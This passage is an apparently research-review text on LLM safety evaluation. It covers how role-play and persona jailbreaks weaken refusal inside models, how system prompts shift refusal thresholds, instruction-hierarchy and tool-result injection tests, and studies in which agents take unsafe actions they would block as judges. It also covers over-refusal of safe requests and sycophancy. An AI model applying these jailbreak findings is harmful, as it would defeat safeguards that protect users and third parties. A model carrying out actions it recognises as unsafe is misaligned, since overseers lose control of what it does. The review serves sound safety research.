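This is good evidence that the scenario and the closing instructions act partly through different parts of Llama, but it comes from one wrapper and one benchmark. The method is also not a practical defence, because the replacement values come from running the same request without the component, and a developer who receives an unlabelled prompt does not have the request in that form.

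It is unclear what the three heads respond to. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. But swapping the heads' outputs between different wordings of the same kind of instruction also changed harmful compliance, lowering it by 12.5 points in one case and raising it by 25.0 in another.

### Do all jailbreaks work this way?

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of jailbreak in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Persona framing left the harm signal strong and weakened the refusal signal, much as in the role-play study. Rewriting the request to make its meaning seem milder weakened the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Hiding the request in code weakened both.

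The rewriting attacks succeeded despite an active refusal signal at the end of the prompt, so a strong signal there evidently does not guarantee a refusal. The harm signal returned once the models began writing their harmful answers, strongly for persona framing and rewriting and more weakly for code, but by then the models were already complying. When Chua and colleagues trained the models so that the harm and refusal signals rise together, the average success rate over four attacks fell to less than a quarter of its earlier level in both models.

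Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied persona without a role-play prompt. They extracted a "compliant persona" direction from instructions to behave compliantly and added it to the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of its answers bypassed refusal coherently. Another 56.2% were degenerate text.

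Zhong and Li conclude that persona blocks refusal late in the network, after the model has computed it. Their strongest result came from removing the persona direction at layer 20, which restored refusal to 96.8%, but they had added the direction at that same layer, so this largely undid their own change. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect, as expected, because it had not yet been added. Removing it at layer 22 was a more informative test. This restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%.

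In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) made the widest comparison of attack methods. They applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, producing a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts, and tested five open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal state at the end of a prompt whether the attempt will succeed. On methods included in their training data, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% accurate for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing.

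On jailbreak methods left out of training, the probes' accuracy usually averaged below 70% and was often worse than guessing. The exception was the Mistral model, which had the least safety training. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features and share no single direction. The low accuracy could also be partly because some methods succeed far more often than others. A probe can then score well on familiar methods by recognising which method was used, but that knowledge is useless or misleading for a new one.

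They also used the probes to guide edits that changed the models' behaviour. A *linear* probe adds up the numbers in the internal state with fixed weights, while a *non-linear* one can also respond to interactions between them. Edits guided by non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects, and nearly doubled the attack success rate on plain harmful requests. This suggests that some of what makes a jailbreak work does not lie along any single direction in the internal state.

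These findings are compatible with the role-play study. Its four wrappers are all of one kind, so they may share a pattern that other jailbreaks lack. Its contrast is an average along one direction. That average can weaken for several reasons, and it would miss non-linear features. The score describes what happened to the harm signal under these wrappers, but it is not a general detector of jailbreaks.

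### Larger and newer models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested one complete wrapper on Llama-3.1-70B with all 520 AdvBench requests. Harmful compliance rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the model still refused 64.8% of the requests. It was much more resistant than the 8-billion-parameter version, which refused only 8.5% in the same wrapper, as measured by the keyword screen. The internal pattern was similar, however. In cases where the wrapper turned a refusal into harmful help, the contrast score averaged over all layers was 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the answer.

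Letting Qwen3-14B reason before answering did not prevent harmful compliance with complete wrappers. Reasoning lowered the compliance rate from 97.4% to 91.1% on AdvBench but left it almost unchanged on HarmBench, at 87.5% without reasoning and 87.9% with it. The researchers also tested automatically generated role-play prompts on the three smaller models, with three candidates for each of 50 requests. For 46–62% of the requests, at least one candidate turned a refusal into harmful help, and the successful prompts showed the same weakening where the answer begins.

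Weng, He and colleagues (2026) give the broadest evidence on the separation between recognizing harm and refusing in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The models' internal states already distinguished harmful from harmless requests before this training, and the training did not systematically improve the distinction. It did strengthen the push towards refusal in all 18 models, and this push also moved towards the final layers.

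In six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, the harm signal remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the push towards refusal was weak until just before the final answer. Some wrappers, however, weaken the harm signal itself. In three models that Weng and colleagues examined, the most successful attack, which wraps the request, had the weakest harm signal of the attacks they compared.

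The relation between persona and refusal may also depend on a model's architecture. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that the persona and refusal directions pointed roughly the same way in two transformers, the standard design, with cosines of 0.58 to 0.82. In three models of other designs, the cosines ranged from −0.49 to about zero. In one test, role-play attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time when only refusal was strengthened, 79.5% when only the persona was suppressed, and 17.5% when both were done. Zhong and Li, however, found slightly negative cosines (−0.18 and −0.28) in the two transformers they tested. A "persona direction" evidently depends on the prompts used to extract it, so different studies may be measuring different things.

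No one has repeated the eight-version experiment on a model with more than 14 billion parameters, a model that reasons before answering, or a leading commercial model. The experiment needs only prompts and answers, so outsiders could run it on commercial models even though they cannot inspect those models' internal states. Chowdhury and colleagues did not run jailbreaks against deployed services, so the separate effects of persona, scenario and closing instructions on those systems remain unmeasured.

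## System prompts

Companies that run chatbots usually judge a new system prompt by whether the model refuses more harmful requests. *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed two ways a safety prompt could increase these refusals. The prompt might help the model recognise harmful requests, or the model might already recognise them and the prompt might make it more likely to refuse. A developer cannot tell which has happened by testing only harmful requests.

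### Refusing more and judging better

Signal detection theory, a method that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, can separate the two. It needs two rates from the same model:

- The *hit rate*, H, is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses.
- The *false-alarm rate*, FA, is the share of safe requests that it refuses.

The theory assumes that each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when this amount passes a threshold. The evidence from safe requests follows a bell curve. The evidence from unsafe requests follows another bell curve of the same width, centred higher. *Discriminability*, d′, is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

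d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. A lower c means more refusals of every kind. Here are two invented models:

| | H | FA | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.96 | 0.21 | 2.56 | −0.47 |

Given 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe requests, Model B would refuse 60 more of the unsafe ones than Model A, but also 110 more of the safe ones. Model B is no better than Model A at distinguishing the two kinds of request, but it would look safer on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests.

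*PsychoSafe* reports a very similar result for Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, comparing a one-line generic system prompt with a long one based on crisis-counselling methods. With the long prompt, refusals of unsafe questions rose from 63.0% to 78.5% (31 more questions), and refusals of safe questions rose from 12.4% to 24.0% (29 more). By the formulas above, d′ barely changed (1.49 to 1.50), while c fell from 0.41 to −0.04. *PsychoSafe* says the long prompt made the model "more conservative".

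### An experiment with 72 system prompts

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested whether this pattern is general. They wrote eight families of system prompt, each with a different priority:

- Answer: answer directly when possible.
- Refuse: turn down harmful requests.
- Clarify: ask about unclear intent.
- Evidence: answer only what the available information supports.
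- Hierarchy: put higher-ranking instructions first.
- Source Isolation: treat quoted or retrieved text as data.
- Safe Help: offer a safe alternative.
- Transform: classify or rewrite a text without obeying it.

Each family has three levels of clarity. Vague prompts only name the priority, explicit prompts also state when it applies, and prompts at the third level add a fallback for uncertain cases. With three wordings at each level, there are 72 system prompts. Ten open-weight models received 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests from HarmBench and XSTest with each system prompt. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received far fewer.

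The researchers measured the influence of each factor with *partial eta squared*. This divides the variation that a factor explains by the sum of that variation and whatever no factor in the analysis explains:

| Factor | Partial eta squared for d′ | Partial eta squared for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.188 |

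These values are not shares of a whole, and those for c add up to more than 1. The calculation for prompt family leaves out all the variation between models. Converting the published test statistics into shares of the total attributes about 91% of the variation in both measures to the choice of model, and only about 2.2% of the variation in c and 0.7% in d′ to prompt family.

Even so, all 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts (average criterion c of 0.302) than under Answer prompts (0.553). For a model with the average d′ of about 2.37, switching from Answer to Refuse prompts would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 81%, and of safe requests from about 4% to 7%. The effects on d′ were smaller and varied in direction across models. Average d′ was somewhat higher under Answer prompts (2.46) than under Evidence (2.25) or Clarify prompts (2.28), and most other differences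 between prompt families were not significant.

The criterion also fell as prompts became clearer, from 0.506 for vague prompts to 0.435 for explicit ones and 0.363 for those with a fallback. This drop may come from mentioning refusal rather than from clarity itself. In the Answer, Clarify, Evidence and Transform families, the vague wordings never mention refusing, while most of the wordings with a fallback tell the model to refuse or decline something harmful.

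### Six kinds of response

Gupta and Tanwisuth also sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds. For this they added 2,520 items from IHEval, a benchmark of aligned and conflicting instructions. Each kind of response became more common under the prompts that asked for it:

| Kind of response | Under the matching prompts | Under all other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance | 49.0% | 43.0% |
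| Clarifying question | 47.4% | 32.3% |
| Refusal | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| Keeping to higher-ranking instructions | 9.12% | 1.32% |
| Safe help | 6.75% | 2.77% |
| Treating outside text as data | 0.96% | 0.23% |

A system prompt therefore made a type of answer more likely but did not guarantee it. Even under Refuse prompts, only about one in five responses were refusals, though many of the requests did not call for one. About three quarters of the items came from IHEval, so these percentages are weak evidence about harmful requests in particular.

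The categories also affect d′ and c, because the analysis counted only outright refusals as refusals. When a model declined a harmful request and offered a safe alternative, the analysis counted the response as a miss. A Safe Help prompt could therefore improve a model's answers and still lower its measured d′.

### How well the result holds up

The three commercial models have responses to only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt. All 13 models share 8 unsafe and 20 safe requests, so with three wordings, each model has 24 responses to unsafe requests for each combination of prompt family and clarity. If a model refuses all 24, changing one refusal to an answer lowers its d′ by 0.50, more than twice the gap between Answer and Evidence prompts. The reported d′ values of 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5 are therefore a poor basis for ranking the two models. The main finding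 also holds for the ten open-weight models alone, where partial eta squared for prompt family was 0.063 for d′ and 0.360 for c.

A more serious problem is that all the safe requests are from XSTest, while 400 of the 600 unsafe ones are from HarmBench, so a model could separate many of them by style. This distorts d′ more than the comparison between prompts, because each model saw the same requests under every prompt. Still, many easily recognised requests could hide an improvement on difficult ones. The pattern was similar (0.060 for d′ and 0.215 for c) on the 28 shared requests, which all come from XSTest, but that is a very small set.

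The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that was given only the responses. One human rater checked 105 responses and agreed with the final labels on 68.6%. The judge identified 18 of the rater's 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, so the figures for safe help are unreliable. All 105 responses came from the three commercial models, so nobody checked the labels for the open-weight models, which provide most of the evidence.

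The statistical analysis also assumes that a prompt family shifts every model by the same amount. If a family improved judgement in some models and worsened it in others, most of that would count as unexplained variation. The study is good evidence that no family reliably improves discriminability across models, but a particular prompt may still improve it for a particular model.

*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to safe and unsafe requests from a single benchmark. It tests the effect of attaching a blank white image, with the instructions unchanged, in 22 model settings. The criterion clearly moved in 17 settings, towards more refusal in ten and less in seven. Discriminability showed no clear change in 11 settings, fell in eight and rose in three. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3%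 of the answers. Willingness to refuse therefore also shifts when the requests are better matched and the judge is better checked, but context can reduce discriminability too.

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models act, points out that the criterion, c, reflects every bias in a model's responses, including a preference for one answer word. A system prompt that merely encouraged a stock refusal phrase could therefore lower c without making the model more cautious. The study also found that a model's criterion on the study's own test did not consistently predict its criterion on other tests.

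### When the user contradicts the system prompt

A system prompt is useful only if the model keeps following it when a user's request conflicts with it. Some developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system messages outrank user messages, which outrank text returned by tools.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on rules about things like forbidden words, topics and tools. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and kept to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with instructions hidden in tool results. Overall scores ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

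The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. When users directly asked a model to break a rule, compliance averaged 78.3% if the prompt simply stated the rule and 93.2% if it added clauses such as an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. The score was 85.0% when the prompt also dictated the exact refusal, but that test was stricter because models had to give that refusal as well as keep the rule. Some of the gain from stricter wording could again come from a greater willingness to refuse, since refusing is often enough to keep a prohibition. Comparing how well models handle permitted requests under each wording would test this.

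System prompts did much worse in an experiment by Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*. They gave 14 open-weight models short instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as different naming styles for the same piece of data. They counted the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, and a later message contradicted it, the operator's instruction won:

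- 6–17% of the time in Qwen 3 models;
- 12–42% in Qwen 3.5 models;
- 63% and 76% in the two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow a hierarchy.

Part of the gap between the two studies may come from the instructions. McCauley and colleagues' system prompts set explicit rules that the user then challenged, whereas Laddha and colleagues' instructions were competing preferences. The models also differed, and *IH-Benchmark* included many stronger commercial ones.

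Laddha and colleagues also moved the operator's text, unchanged, into a labelled user message at the start of the conversation. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model tested followed the text more often there than in the system message, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role may not be the cause, because the chat software also puts tool descriptions in the system message, where they may compete with the operator's text. The effect did not appear in formatting tasks, which had no tools. Whichever instruction they followed, the models rarely mentioned the conflict. In two-way conflicts, at most 2.9% of replies flagged it or hedged.

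*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) likewise found no common rule among eight models. Some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and in others the choice of channel had no effect. All three studies rely mainly on harmless instructions, such as those about format, style and tool use. They show that a system prompt's authority varies greatly, but they do not show how often a user can override a safety rule that the model was also trained to follow.

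### Personas assigned by the operator

Operators often use the system prompt to give a model a character or a job. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ordinary prompts affect resistance to jailbreaks in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*. They ran three known attack methods on seven older open-weight models, keeping the attack text fixed and adding one of five personality descriptions as the system prompt.

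In 18 of the 21 combinations of model and attack, at least one personality raised the attack success rate above the default. One rate rose from 2% to 58%, and another fell from 54% to 2%. Harmful requests never succeeded without an attack, whatever the personality, so personalities changed the success rate only when combined with an attack. No personality was consistently safer. The personality that raised one rate to 58% barely changed the same model's rate under the other two attacks. Job descriptions that users had shared online had similar effects, changing one model's rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%, depending on the description.

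The size of these effects is uncertain. Each rate comes from only 50 AdvBench requests. On two other sets of harmful requests, no attacks succeeded against the model whose rate had risen to 58%, whatever its personality, but for these sets the researchers used a less reliable judge based on a list of refusal phrases. When Park and colleagues paraphrased the personality descriptions for one model and attack, the average success rate rose by 6 to 17 percentage points, though the ranking of the five personalities stayed the same.

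Park and colleagues tested no harmless requests, so their results cannot separate a change in criterion from a change in discriminability. The same problem affects a more encouraging result in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), where a "Safety Monitor" persona raised refusals of attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) tested both kinds of request and found that, at the start of a conversation, models with a persona answered more harmful requests and refused more harmless ones than models without a persona. A shift in the criterion alone would move both refusal rates in the same direction, so the personas made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. As conversations went on, refusals of harmful requests rose towards the level of models without a persona.

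It is also unclear whether a persona that is risky in one model will be risky in another. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) ranked prompted personas by danger and found that the rankings agreed well across model families, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.96. Park and colleagues, however, found that the effects of personas changed with both the model and the attack. The studies used different personas and models, and Park and colleagues' fixed jailbreak texts may have added further interactions. Developers who change a persona would therefore need to test it on the model they use, with and without attacks.

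## User details, answer formats and interfaces

Details that users mention about themselves can change which answer is safe. A general guide to losing weight is harmless for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in a teenager recovering from anorexia. If the teenager also mentions her religion, that should not change the answer. Anyone who varies user details in a test therefore has to decide in advance which ones should change the answer.

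### Facts that should change the answer

*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) examined how much the safety of ordinary advice depends on who receives it. The study used 48 questions about health and personal finance, based on the kinds of questions people ask on Reddit. People with professional experience in each field wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 facts, including income, debts, health, family situation, ethnicity and religion.

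In the first experiment, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without any user facts. A judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored every answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for an unspecified user and then for a user with a particular profile. The table gives the range of average scores across the three models and two subjects:

| User's vulnerability | Judge without the profile | Judge with the profile |
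|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.6–5.1 | 5.1–5.8 |
| Medium | 4.6–5.1 | 4.0–4.9 |
| High | 4.6–5.1 | 2.8–3.2 |

The answers were the same in both columns, and only the information given to the judge changed. One profile described a 17-year-old girl who had recently regained weight after anorexia. The answer to a question about losing weight was reasonable as general advice but dangerous for her, because it recommended regular weighing and a calorie deficit and mentioned eating disorders only in a warning at the end.

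The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. The judge's instructions allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources, so up to half of the two-point drop could come from that rule. No experts checked the scores. In another example, a delivery driver with credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues criticise the answer for suggesting a savings account, which would earn less than the debt costs, but it also advised him to pay off high-interest debt, so a financial adviser might have scored it higher.

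The second experiment put some of the facts into the prompt:

1. For each of eight themes, 10 professionals ranked the 14 facts by their relevance to safe advice, and 100 regular users of language models ranked them by how likely they would be to mention them.
2. The researchers took the top one, three or five facts from a ranking and filled them in from each profile. For a question about debt, the first fact was income, the next two were debts and savings, and the last two were family situation and health.
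3. A language model turned each set of facts into five differently worded introductions, which the researchers placed before the question.
4. The same three models answered, and the judge again scored the answers with and without the full profile.

When the prompt included five facts about the user, the score for highly vulnerable users, judged with the full profile, rose from about 3 to almost 4. The gap between scores judged with and without the profile shrank from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from more than 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health. Disclosure therefore closed about half of the gap or more in finance, although the study calls its effect "minimal".

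The answers may not have improved by that much. The judge without the profile still read the prompt, so it now had some information about the user's circumstances and may have scored more strictly. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because it is about the size of the one-point adjustment in the judge's instructions. Those instructions also stated that the model had no information about the user's background, which was no longer true. The experiment supports giving the judge a full profile, but it doesn't show how well models use the facts that users tell them.

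Choosing the facts from the professionals' ranking rather than the users' ranking made no significant difference. The two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance, so a large difference was unlikely.

### Facts that should make no difference

Neither group ranked religion or ethnicity among the top five facts for any theme, which is some evidence that these facts usually shouldn't change the advice. But experts may not always agree on which facts matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the professionals' agreement was 0.84 for managing debt but only 0.15 for substance use and other risky habits.

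In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested whether models refuse harmless tasks more often when the prompt mentions a particular group. They used 15 short personas, such as "a Muslim person" or "a physically-disabled person", with 16 open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, how polite a text is, or how offensive it is, with nine prompt wordings for each task.

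False refusals averaged 1.4% for the logical task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Two Llama 2 models account for most of the offensiveness average, and the other 14 models average only about 5% on that task. In a statistical comparison of the four factors, the choice of model had the most influence, followed by the task, the persona and the wording.

The personas still had clear effects in some models. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised the refusal rate from zero to 17.3% for Qwen1.5-32B and from almost zero to 13.2% for Gemma2-9B. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person and 8.3% for a Muslim person, compared with 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The mention of race itself may have triggered many of the refusals, since the rates for Black and White personas were both high.

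These persona prompts asked how a member of a group would label a text, without saying that the user belonged to that group. A model might reasonably decline to speak for a whole group. The study therefore doesn't show that models refuse Black users more often than others. A test of that would need users to mention their own race in passing while making an unrelated request. The refusal counts may also include some ordinary answers, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues detected refusals by their opening phrases. One of these was "no,", which could also begin an answer to a prompt that asks "Would a Black person classify...?"

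### Setting the expected answer

A benchmark that varies user facts needs an expected answer for each combination of question and fact. Here are three possible additions to the question about losing weight:

| Fact in the prompt | What should change | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The user is recovering from anorexia | No calorie deficit or weighing routine, and a referral to the people treating her | Giving the general guide anyway |
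| The user is Baptist | Nothing of substance | A refusal, or worse advice |
| The user is 17 | Advice suited to someone still growing | Adult calorie targets, or a refusal to discuss food at all |

A test that only rewards consistency would penalise a model for responding correctly to the first fact, while a test that keeps the question's original label would wrongly pass the general guide. A tester also can't simply average the effects of all user facts, because a large change is desirable for some facts and a fault for others.

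### Multiple-choice and open-ended versions

The required answer format can also affect refusals. Some of Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues' prompts let the model explain its answer, while others allowed only a label. On the offensiveness task, Llama3-8B refused 54.6% of the prompts that allowed an explanation, but only 23.5% of prompts overall. If the three levels of strictness were equally common, as the sampling was meant to ensure, it refused only about 8% of the stricter prompts. The two Llama 2 models seem to have refused less often when an explanation was allowed, although the paper lists them as examples of the same trend as Llama3-8B. Llama2-7B refused 60.9% of the prompts that allowed an explanation but 76.5% overall.

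Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared two formats directly, using 220 items from five tests. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered each item once with a list of options and once in their own words. They did this both in a single call and in a simple setup that combined several answers, for a total of 4,400 responses:

| Test | Desired behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
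|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Not adopting the user's opinion just to please | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | Not relying on stereotypes | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | Answering correctly | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | Answering general knowledge questions correctly | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

On the three safety tests, scores differed by about 5 to 20 points between the multiple-choice and open-ended formats. But Gringras used software to extract the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers and a language-model judge to assess open-ended ones, with separate criteria for each test. Unlike a check of the letter against the key, a judge may accept a hedged answer. The study therefore can't separate any change in the models' behaviour from the effect of the scoring method.

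The format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice version of the sycophancy test (57.1% vs. 42.1%) but lower on the open-ended version (60.0% vs. 75.0%). This may be because multiple choice shows the model the answer that agrees with the user, but Gringras did not test this explanation.

### A multi-step system that loses the options

Many applications pass a request through several calls to a model. The software that organises these calls is often called a *scaffold*. In the main part of the study, Gringras tested six models on four safety benchmarks, either directly or through one of three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The scaffold that made the most difference, *map-reduce*, works as follows:

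1. The model receives the full question and divides it into sub-questions.
2. Separate calls, known as workers, answer the sub-questions. Each worker sees only its own.
3. A final call receives the workers' answers along with the original question and options, and chooses an answer.

Map-reduce lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points, from 75.9% to 68.6%. The other two scaffolds, one with simple tools and one with a critic that reviews the first answer, each lowered it by 0.8 points.

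The first step of map-reduce usually discarded the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, half of the original questions contained option markers, but only 8 of 423 worker prompts did. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a multiple-choice response.

Gringras then restored the options to every worker's prompt and tested five models on 200 items from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama 4. The restored prompts also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may account for some of the improvement. Still, losing the options probably explains much of the drop on these two benchmarks for most of the models.

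The 7.3-point average combines different results. Accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 19.3 points, while the score on a mixture of safe and unsafe requests rose by 8.4. Part of that rise came from fewer false refusals. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of the safe requests instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Three quarters of the requests in this benchmark are safe, so a model that refuses fewer requests of both kinds can get a better score.

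Map-reduce had opposite effects on different models in the sycophancy items. The share of answers that resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The average over five models barely changed, from 33.8% to 34.2%. These opposing effects are one reason the type of scaffold accounts for only 0.5% of the variation in the whole study.

Details about the user may have contributed to the split. The sycophancy prompts describe the user, and the models sometimes copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Opus 4.6 did this for about half of the items, and Llama 4 did it for about a quarter. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when it copied these details and 46.0% of the time when it did not. However, the items with and without copied details were different, so the copying may not have caused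 the sycophancy.

The critic scaffold also lowered accuracy on BBQ questions that can be answered from the accompanying passage, from 84.9% to 67.9%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 96.8% to 98.6%, on questions where the right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. In a follow-up experiment, Gringras compared chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Strong instructions to look for bias gave lower overall BBQ accuracy than minimal ones in all six models, by 1.0 to 22.6 points. The wording of a scaffold's internal prompts can therefore make a model too cautious, even when the user's question stays the same.

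Opus 4.6 was both a test subject and the main model used to build the testing software. Without its results, the loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### Forcing the model to reply with a letter

Multiple-choice questions usually come with an instruction to reply only with a letter. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested whether this instruction affects refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They used WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

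Without the answer options, Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. With the options and the instruction to reply with only a letter, they almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused without them. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the others. A high score on this kind of test shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge when a user asks an open question.

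The two versions differed in their system prompts as well as their options and instructions, so Epifantsev and colleagues ran a more precise test. They selected 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form but answered correctly in multiple choice, and kept the options in every prompt. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with "I", because 99.5% of Llama's refusals to the open-ended questions began that way, compared with 1.7% of its other answers.

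This probability was between 34% and 52% when the prompt had only a sentence introducing the question as multiple choice. Adding the letter-only instruction cut it to about 5%. The effect was similar for three wordings of the instruction, and for placing it in the system prompt or the user's message. In these questions, the output instruction suppressed refusal, not the presence of options alone.

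This could help explain why closing instructions, which included output instructions, had the largest separate effect in Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play experiment. But the closing instructions also contained a task and rules, and nobody has tested the three separately.

A single-letter answer also gives the user less information than a written explanation, because the question already lists the possible answers. Testers have to decide whether choosing the correct letter counts as harmful compliance before they treat the lack of refusals as a safety failure.

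Disabling the ten attention heads in Llama that most strongly promoted answer letters raised the probability of a reply beginning with "I" from less than 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads had little effect. The selected heads therefore contribute to the suppression, but most of it remained without them. In Qwen, disabling the corresponding heads did not bring refusals back.

### Judging an action and taking it

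Some interfaces leave the model free to decline but change the question it has to answer. *SameFact* tests whether a safety fact has the same influence when a model judges an action as when it chooses one. In each of its 300 matched pairs, an AI agent is about to take an action through a software tool. For example, the agent may be about to send an outside recipient a dataset that contains either individual medical records or only regional totals. Other pairs change whether someone has authorised the action, whether a rule permits it, or whether it falls within the agreed purpose.

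Six models responded to both versions through three interfaces:

- **Judgment:** the model decides whether to allow or block the action.
- **Checkpoint:** the model either chooses the action or stops, knowing that the software will only record its decision.
- **Open choice:** the model continues its work and may take the action, do something else or stop.

*SameFact* measures *sensitivity*, the difference that the safety fact makes to the response. For judgments, this is the share of unsafe actions blocked minus the share of safe actions blocked. For the other two interfaces, it is the share of safe actions taken minus the share of unsafe actions taken. A model that always responded correctly would score 100 points, and one that ignored the fact would score zero:

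| Model | Judgment | Checkpoint | Open choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

All six models were less sensitive when choosing an action than when judging it. GLM blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions as a judge but took 98.3% of them when given an open choice. Mistral and DeepSeek scored similarly as judges, but Mistral's sensitivity was more than three times DeepSeek's in the open choice.

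The decline also depended on the kind of fact. When the pairs differed in whether an explicit rule permitted the action, all six models scored above 83 points as judges. In the open choice, Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax still scored between 73 and 80, but DeepSeek fell to 5.8 and GLM to 4.4.

These models may recognise a danger and then fail to act on it, but only the judgment prompts asked explicitly about safety. The action prompts asked whether the proposed action was the correct next step and told the models that they were working in a harmless simulation. The test records only the first response, so a model might still have stopped later.

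Two people independently reviewed 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 of them on all five criteria. Their most common doubt was whether the unsafe version was clearly unsafe. Doubtful pairs could lower scores overall, but they don't easily explain the large differences between columns, because all three interfaces used the same pairs.

### Framing and available actions

The checkpoint differs from the open choice in both its framing and the actions it allows. *SameFact* separates the two with a 2×2 experiment on the same pairs. The framing was either a checkpoint or an ordinary continuation of the task. The model could either choose only between the proposed action and stopping, or also take other actions. The table gives the sensitivity in points:

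| Model | Checkpoint, two choices | Checkpoint, open choice | Ordinary framing, two choices | Ordinary framing, open choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
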